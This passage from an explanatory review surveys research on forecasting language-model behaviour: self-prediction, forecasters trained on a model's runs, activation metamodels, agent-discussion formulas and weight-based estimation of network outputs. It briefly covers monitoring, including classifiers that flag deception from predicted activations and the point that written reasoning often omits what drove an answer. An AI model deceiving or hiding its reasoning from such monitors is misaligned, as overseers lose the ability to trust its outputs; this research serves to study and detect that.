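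The last row of the table shows that a prediction can be good without involving the target model. But the average of other models works only where models behave alike. Models differed most on a set of tests that measured whether agents follow a company's policy. There, the average's correlation was −0.09, and the best of the 15 methods that Blandfort and Pawar tried reached only 0.24. The agents' tasks were also long conversations, and a predictor given the "exact questions" received only the beginnings.

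These results are compatible with Binder's. A network can compute a one-word answer in a single forward pass, but no single pass computes how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of their habits, but the training changed those habits, so their answers partly described the models as they were before the training.

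### Forecasters trained on one model's runs

Researchers can predict what a model will do by training a separate network on its past behavior, instead of asking the model to describe itself. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) builds such forecasters for two small reasoning models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. A forecaster takes one complete run as input (the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer) and makes one of two predictions in a single forward pass.

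The first is how likely the model is to give the same answer if it runs again on the same prompt. To find the actual likelihood, Levy and colleagues ran the model ten times. If seven runs answered "true", each of those seven agrees with six of the other nine, so its score is 6/9, or 0.67.

The second prediction is how much each part of the prompt matters to the answer. To measure this, the researchers removed one sentence or paragraph at a time and ran the model ten times on each shortened prompt. If the answer appears in 80% of runs with the full prompt and in 20% without a particular sentence, that sentence scores (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

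Each forecaster began as a copy of the model it had to predict, with a new output stage that gives a number instead of a word. Levy and colleagues compared the forecasters with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were given the same runs and asked for the same predictions without special training. They also tried simple signals from inside the model being predicted. For reruns they used the probability of the answer's tokens, and for removed text they used the amount of attention from the answer to each part of the prompt. The table shows rank correlations with the true scores.

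| Predictor | OLMo, reruns | OLMo, removed text | Qwen, reruns | Qwen, removed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Simple internal signal | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

#### Why training beat reading

Claude and GPT-5.4 had to take the target model's written reasoning at face value, though such reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. A forecaster learns from thousands of runs what the reasoning looks like when the answer later changes, even if a reader would notice nothing unusual.

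For reruns, the experiments support this explanation. Without the reasoning text, the OLMo forecaster's score dropped from 0.57 to 0.32, about the same as Claude and GPT-5.4 scored with the text. A forecaster that started from random weights, with no earlier training on English, still reached 0.48. Training on the target's runs evidently mattered more than reading ability. The OLMo forecaster had started as a copy of OLMo, but OLMo itself scored only 0.16 on reruns and 0.23 on removed text when asked to make the predictions about its own run.

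On the removed-text task, leaving out the reasoning lowered the score only from 0.723 to 0.714 in the closest comparison, although Levy and colleagues write that it hurts both tasks substantially. The forecaster seems to have learned which parts of a prompt tend to decide the answer, which it could do without following the reasoning. Its lead over Claude on OLMo's runs was also small.

The results on reruns varied with the type of problem. Most of the OLMo forecaster's lead came from logic puzzles, where it scored 0.63, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.07 for Claude. When OLMo had to check claims against Wikipedia, Claude was slightly ahead, with 0.61 against 0.58. On mathematical word problems, no predictor scored above 0.14.

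Like a surrogate for a simulation, a forecaster may fail outside the range of its training data. After training on two of the three problem types, the rerun forecaster scored between 0.01 and 0.24 on the third. Brief further training on the third type raised the scores to between 0.19 and 0.54.

Levy and colleagues estimate that each forecast takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that Claude or GPT-5.4 would need. But producing the training data takes a lot of computation. The prompts used to test forecasts about removed text had an average of 58 removable parts, so measuring the true scores for one prompt took almost 600 runs. The method saves computation only if someone needs a great many forecasts about the same model.

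### Before the first word of the answer

Levy's forecaster needs a finished run, whereas *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) tries to predict something about a model's answer before the model writes any of it. As Qwen3.5-9B reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector of activations for every token. The paper trains networks to take one middle layer's vectors for the prompt and predict the average vector that the same layer will produce over the whole answer.

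The study used 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with four sampled answers to each. Some networks predicted only the average over possible answers, and others also predicted how much the answers would vary. On new prompts from the same collection, the better of two methods had a rank correlation of 0.83 between predicted and actual variation. On two other collections, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.68. Both methods predicted fairly well which prompts would lead to more varied answers, but they overestimated the variance by 30% to 96%.

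An average activation is useful only if it reveals something about behaviour. He and Jiralerspong trained simple classifiers to recognise behaviours such as deception from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the predicted activations. In all four groups they tested, this identified the behaviours better than a classifier that worked directly from the prompt's activations, although some gains were small. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, had labelled the answers for each behaviour, and the researchers did little to check these labels against human judgement.

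The activations of the older Qwen2.5 on a prompt also predicted the average answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, almost as well as those models' own activations did. Much of what the method predicts probably comes from the prompt, such as its topic and the kind of answer it calls for, and would be similar for any competent model. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that other models' behaviour is often the best guide to what a model will do.

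This kind of forecast could help a company decide which prompts to examine before its model answers them. But nobody could work out the text of an answer from it, because many different answers have nearly the same average activation.

### One decision or a whole discussion

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) examines whether a simple formula could replace a group of language-model agents that influence each other, since running such a group takes a lot of computation. It uses 9,455 recorded discussions in which 32 agents, all running on the same small language model, agreed or disagreed with a statement over eight rounds. Some pairs of agents had a positive relationship, some had a negative one, and most had none.

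The formula estimates the probability that an agent will agree in the next round. Its basic version uses the agent's current and first opinions, the round number and the average opinion of the whole group. A second version adds the number of the agent's neighbours and their opinions, and a third adds opinions from earlier rounds.

Itkin tested each version in two ways. In one-step prediction, the formula receives the recorded opinions up to a given round and predicts those in the next round. Each prediction starts from the recorded opinions, so earlier mistakes don't carry over. In the other test, the formula receives only the opening opinions and generates all eight rounds itself, so each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. The same distinction between a predictor and a simulator mattered for cellular automata.

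Using neighbours' opinions improved one-step prediction in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test condition. It also improved the forecast of the group's average opinion in 14 of them, but the gain was statistically clear in only six. Using earlier opinions improved one-step prediction in 15 combinations but did not clearly improve the group forecast overall.

In one case, better predictions of individual agents came with a worse forecast for the group. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and discussed matters of opinion, with new questions and a new network of relationships. The second column of the table gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each formula assigned to the opinion an agent adopted next. The group's average opinion ranges from −1, if all agents disagree, to 1, if all agree.

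| Information in the formula | Probability given to the real next opinion | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own opinions only | 80% | 0.17 |
| Plus the group average | 83% | 0.42 |
| Plus neighbours' opinions | 87% | 0.53 |

Errors about individuals can cancel out or add up. Suppose a formula gets 4 of the 32 agents wrong. If it wrongly predicts that two agree and two disagree, the predicted group average is still correct. If it wrongly predicts that all four agree, the average is off by 0.25, and in the next round of the prediction their neighbours respond to the wrong opinions. Both cases get the same one-step score.

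The errors in the group forecasts were often large even where neighbours' opinions helped. For agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and discussing factual questions, the formula was off by about 0.49, equivalent to a 24-point error in the share of agents who agree. In a later experiment with 24 new statements, Itkin gave the formulas data from the first three rounds, and using earlier opinions then improved the forecasts for Qwen agents. But an even simpler formula, fitted to those three rounds, did better than the one that used the network of relationships.

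Agents on real tasks are harder to predict because they choose among far more than two actions. A high score at predicting an agent's next action is therefore weak evidence that the same predictor can forecast how a long task will end.

### Averages calculated from the weights

All these forecasters learn from examples of behaviour. A group at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, instead designed a calculation that uses only the network's weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate a network's average output over all its possible inputs without running it on any of them. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results.

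These networks are much simpler than language models. They consist only of layers of neurons, with no attention. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as in a network before training.

#### One neuron

Suppose the sum that enters a neuron follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Half the time the sum is negative and the neuron outputs zero. The other half of the time the output equals the sum, and the positive half of a bell curve has an average of about 0.8σ. The neuron's average output is therefore half of that:

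average output = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The same method gives the variance of the output without random sampling. The average square is σ²/2, since half of the squares become zero, and subtracting the square of the average leaves about 0.34σ². If σ is 5, the average output is about 2.0 and the variance is about 8.5.

#### From layer to layer

The next layer's sums have averages and variances too, and these follow from the weights. Let neuron A have σ = 5 and neuron B have σ = 3, with independent inputs, so that their average outputs are 2.0 and 1.2. A third neuron, C, receives A's output minus half of B's. The average of its sum is

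2.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4

and the variance, which uses the squares of the weights, is

0.34 × 25 + 0.25 × 0.34 × 9 ≈ 9.3

so the standard deviation is about 3.05. If C's sum followed a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its average output would be

μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and φ is the curve's height there. This gives about 2.04.

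The exact answer for this tiny network is 1.74. The estimate is 17% too high because C's sum does not follow a bell curve. Only two neurons feed into it, and each outputs zero half the time, so its distribution is lumpy. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of outputs and its distribution is much closer to a bell curve, so the method works best there.

Neurons that share inputs also tend to rise and fall together, so a more accurate version tracks how every pair of neurons varies together. Still more accurate versions track groups of three or four neurons, which captures some of the ways their values depart from a bell curve, but they need more computation. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general method as alternating between an exact step and a step that simplifies the result, so that the amount of information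 to track doesn't grow too large.

#### The gain over sampling

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, and used about 17 billion random inputs to determine the true averages. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's mean squared error was in some cases over 100 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. The error of sampling is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so sampling would have needed over 100 times as much computation to match the method. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. The advantage in running time is smaller for now, because some minor operations in the researchers' code take up most of the time.

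The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs, which is the main purpose of the research. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* presents beating random sampling as a way to help prevent catastrophic failures of AI systems. A test of 5,695 random inputs will probably miss an output that occurs once in 500,000. With about the same computation, Wu and colleagues' method estimated the probabilities of such outputs with an error of less than 30%, without identifying any input that produces them.

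This is an exception to the rule that one has to run a program to know its output, but it concerns the average over all inputs, which can be easy to calculate even when finding the output for a particular input takes a full run. For example, about half the cells in a long row of rule 30 are black, although nobody knows a formula for the color of each cell.

#### Deep, narrow and trained networks

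The approximation errors build up from layer to layer, while the accuracy of sampling does not depend on the number of layers. With eight hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more information can make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the estimate has to be very precise.

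Trained networks are the most important open case. Random weights have no pattern, so approximation errors tend to stay small, but training gives the weights a structure that the method ignores. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the imitating network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random examples, perhaps because its weights stopped being random during training.

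Some researchers conjecture that a calculation from the weights can always match sampling if it can also use a record of how training produced those weights. They call this a bold claim themselves. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Language models are harder to predict because their inputs are texts people write, which follow no known formula, and because they use attention and generate their answers one token at a time.
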